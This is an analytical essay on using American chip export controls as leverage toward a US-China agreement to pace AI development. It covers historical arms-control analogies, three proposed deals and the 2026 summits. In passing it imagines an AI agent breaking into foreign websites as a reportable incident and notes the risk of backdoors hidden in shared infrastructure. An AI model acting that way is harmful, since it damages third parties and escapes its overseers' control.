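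The United States tried to turn its lead into an agreement in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have given them up once an international authority controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A leader can instead offer restraint first, which raises *q*. The follower gets some relief before promising anything, and it can judge the leader by what the leader has already done. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others also refrained, and within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Each side's ability to detect atmospheric explosions from outside the other's territory helped.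 However, a rival may benefit from the restraint without returning it. When the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests in August 1985, the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

A country may lose little by being the first to restrain its AI companies. ChinaTalk estimates how much China relies on following American work, and concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China. But outsiders can't detect a slowdown inside a company as easily as they can detect a halt in nuclear testing.

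The coalition could also negotiate while obstruction continues. The follower would gain something specific, such as access to chips, which raises *K*. It would need little trust in the leader, because the two sides could exchange concessions in small steps and stop if either cheated. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and at the same time offered talks on limiting them. The Soviet Union walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983 but returned in 1985, and two years later both sides agreed to scrap that class of missile. The pressure didn't prevent a deal, but a delay of several years would use up any American lead in AI.

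The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants to extend the American lead to gain "more time and leverage" while using talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

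### Whether a larger lead makes a deal more likely

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months to give democracies the leverage to get Beijing to cooperate. A remark by McGuire at a Council on Foreign Relations panel supports this. According to VOA, he said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on AI. A much longer lead might end that hope and make a deal more attractive to Beijing.

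The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also recommends pressure, alongside narrowly targeted talks. It rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as low. If that is right, making violations easy to detect and punish matters more than trust.

Critics reply that no state will agree to be permanently second. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib base their proposed deal on this premise. Some people in Beijing seem to see even a balanced deal as a trap. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* describes a meeting there where the American author brought up Soviet-American nuclear coordination and a Chinese participant answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

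History supports only the weaker claim that a proud state can accept second place for a while if the terms protect it. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to hold its battleship fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one, although it had asked for seven-tenths. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, and Japan avoided a building race it couldn't afford. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936, after fourteen years. That is far more time than most advocates of pacing ask for, but governments could count battleships much more easily than they can measure AI.

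The form of the limit also matters. If both countries slowed to half speed, China would stay behind for as long as the deal lasted. If both agreed to stop at the same ceiling, China could catch up, which makes a common ceiling easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

Anthropic's argument also assumes that a leader with a long lead will still want a deal. President Trump took the opposite view in September, when he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A longer lead may make Beijing more willing to make concessions but also convince Washington that it doesn't need them.

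An article in Lawfare argues that a temporary lead is worth little because military technology spreads quickly and the competition has no end point. On this view, Beijing can refuse poor terms and wait. The argument is weaker if AI soon automates AI research, since a lead of a few months might then matter a great deal.

Obstruction also affects whether anyone could verify a deal. Smuggled chips are hidden, so inspectors would struggle to count them. Controls also push Chinese developers toward Huawei's chips, which are much harder to count than TSMC's because foreign inspectors can't easily watch the factories that make them. A government that wants both a lead and an agreement should put enforcement against smuggling ahead of further bans, since finding hidden chips helps with both.

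The best argument for a large lead is that it gives the coalition something to trade, but that works only if China knows what it must do in return. The United States has not said what China would have to do to get a control lifted. Even if it did, Beijing might doubt that the offer would last. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* expects Congress to add more export controls, and a future president could drop a promise made by this one. Allies would have doubts too, because a government that gave up sales to China would feel cheated if Washington then lifted the ban in exchange for something that mainly benefited Americans.

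### Three proposed agreements

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, meaning hold it back, to get both countries to pace theirs. Restrictions on chips and rented compute are the obvious means. In March 2025, they had argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration was the rational response to Chinese progress. The new proposal adds a threat to that earlier case for cooperation.

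Under such a deal, China would gain relief from the restrictions and an American slowdown. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, provides figures for estimating the value of that relief. The research firm projects the ratio of American compute to all the compute available to Chinese companies. If Washington makes deals with Beijing over access to compute, it expects the ratio to peak at 7 in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. With strict enforcement, the ratio would be 12 in 2027 and between 5 and 17 in 2030, depending on how fast China's chip industry grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, strict enforcement would add about four months to the American lead in 2027 (ln(12/7) / ln 5 = 0.33 years) and four to nine months in 2030.

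A few months of compute gives Washington useful but not overwhelming leverage. Beijing has also let in few of the H200s that Washington approved, so it may not concede much for permission to buy more. It might value access to rented chips more. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that two-fifths of China's AI compute came through the cloud loophole. Washington could restore that access quickly and withdraw it again if China broke the deal.

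A mutual limit on the pace of AI development would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but to check the pace they would have to measure how fast unreleased models are improving inside each country's companies. A workable deal would probably limit something easier to measure, such as the compute each country may use for a single training run.

The writer Sebastian Mallaby proposed a larger concession to China in an April 2026 New York Times column, which Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026) summarizes. He would scrap chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy, modeled on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, to keep advanced AI from terrorists and rogue states. After visiting four Chinese cities, he had concluded that the two countries were tied in the AI race and that Washington couldn't stop China from building powerful AI.

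Under Mallaby's plan, China would gain chips and recognition as an equal, and getting the chips early would reduce its need to trust the United States. It would have to stop publishing the weights of dangerous models, since terrorists can download them too. That would be a large concession, because open models are how Chinese companies win customers abroad. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons and required inspections of the others, so a close copy would leave American and Chinese laboratories free to race each other while inspectors looked for large clusters elsewhere. The plan could reduce misuse, but it would need a separate limit on the two leaders to buy any time for alignment.

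**A common ceiling.** The most restrictive proposal, and the most detailed about verification, comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The researchers, who work at MIRI, would have the United States and China lead a coalition and start as the only members of its executive council. The rules would apply to everyone:

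- The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that.
- Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.
- Members would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.

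Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblower reports and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one.

The chip limit makes small-scale cheating slow. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ operations (10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds). A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips working together could reach it in about a week, though links between distant sites would slow them down. Inspectors would therefore need to find most of the chips, but not all of them.

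Better algorithms would gradually undermine the ceiling. If they halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run at the ceiling would produce a model that would take eight times as much compute to train today. Negotiators could lower the ceiling, and the research ban is meant to slow such progress, but research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

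Under this deal, China would gain equality and assurance that the United States would not build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead and that the political will doesn't exist yet. Their plan would also stop much useful AI work. It makes sense to someone who thinks alignment may take decades, but someone who thinks a year or two would be enough will think it gives up too much.

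### What the two governments did in 2026

Beijing reacted angrily when Amodei called for pacing AI development and tightening chip controls in the same essay. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (Associated Press, via Boston 25 News). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to slow it down.

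This supports the critics' claim that controls make a deal harder to reach, though Beijing has other reasons to attack a prominent American supporter of chip controls. Other people in China were more open. That same week Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. An account linked to Chinese state media said substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules also bound its own companies. Requiring American restraint first would suit Chinese companies very well.

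Less than two weeks after the commerce ministry's attack, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump refused to slow down American AI or share it. The White House text gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents it would cover or what information each side would send, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

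VOA asked specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that once each government required its own companies to report serious incidents, the two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. An agent that broke into foreign websites might qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

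On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use their next summit, in Shenzhen, to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had urged the two governments to go further and discuss pacing frontier AI development in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Instead, days before the summit, Washington issued its rule on remote access.

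Trump and Xi met anyway on November 19. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action, but nobody has said what counts as "major" or how either side would check the other's compliance.

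Bessent also said the United States was not offering to relax its chip controls. The H200 would remain the most advanced chip China could buy, and he told CNBC to expect no change, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). He described the race as a separate matter in which the United States had to stay ahead. Neither Trump nor Xi committed to pacing. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but in Shenzhen he also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle AI. Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

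After the summit, Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. Rhodium Group expects the administration to keep wavering between deals and strict enforcement, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation.

These events count against the strongest claims on both sides. The November rule didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump or reaching an understanding with him, so controls don't make talks impossible. But GZERO thinks Washington designed the rule to avoid antagonizing China too much, and the results so far have required neither government to give anything up. McGuire suggests that the modest outcome of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Neither the American lead nor American concessions have yet secured a limit on Chinese AI. Washington began approving H200 sales in January without getting one in return.

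### Cooperation that gives little away

Rivals can work together on safety before they are ready to agree to any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of research. It considers the risks that joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

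Some safety work is risky to share. Training models on human feedback makes them better behaved but also more useful, so a laboratory that shared its methods would help its competitors. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons skills can reveal what a government knows about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues found research on verification and shared protocols more suitable for sharing. In the testing exchange that Bessent described, American and Chinese evaluators could likewise compare how they run tests, how they record results and when they call in outsiders, while keeping the dangerous test questions secret.

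Rivals have cooperated on verification before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty. Two countries could run a similar test for AI in a small data center with old chips. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run while the other tried to detect it, and both countries would learn how well inspections work without opening a real laboratory to inspectors. IFP wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center, which could host this test.

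A leader may also gain by giving a safety tool away. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. Methods for keeping AI agents inside a test environment might be a good modern equivalent, though less so if they also showed a competitor how to run much larger swarms of agents.

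Scientists already cooperate more than their governments do. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Strict security rules at the laboratories could end some of this work, so officials should say which subjects scientists may still work on together.

### Signs that obstruction is helping or hurting

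Friendly statements are weak evidence, because both governments can make them while racing. Concessions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence, especially if China makes them in return for a change in a particular control.

| What to watch | Obstruction is helping | Obstruction is hurting |
|---|---|---|
| American terms | Washington says what China must do to have a control lifted, and lifts it when China complies | Washington adds controls without conditions, or drops them for trade concessions alone |
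| China's response to new controls | Beijing makes counteroffers about limits on AI | Beijing suspends talks or restricts minerals again |
| Incident channel | Both sides report embarrassing accidents, with technical evidence | The channel stays unused after a known incident |
| Inspections | Chinese officials discuss counting chips or join a trial | More chips disappear from view, and China refuses any inspection |
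| Chinese laboratories | They keep publishing safety work and meeting foreign researchers | Beijing pools compute in a secret project |
| American laboratories | They accept a limit that China can check | They treat each extra month of lead as a reason to go faster |

A single sign could mislead. China might pool its compute because of a shortage unrelated to superintelligence, or suspend talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. An observer should record what each side was doing before a new control and check whether several signs change together afterwards.

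Two dates early in 2027 will test whether American controls on China's access to compute can lead to an agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the trade truce will run two months past its original November 10 expiry, so it ends around January 10. Foreign data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17 to get American licenses. If Washington offers some of those licenses in return for monitored use of the chips and Beijing accepts, the controls will have produced a small agreement that both sides can check. If Beijing instead lets the truce lapse and moves the work to hidden clusters at home, the controls will have deprived China of some compute but made a later deal harder to verify.
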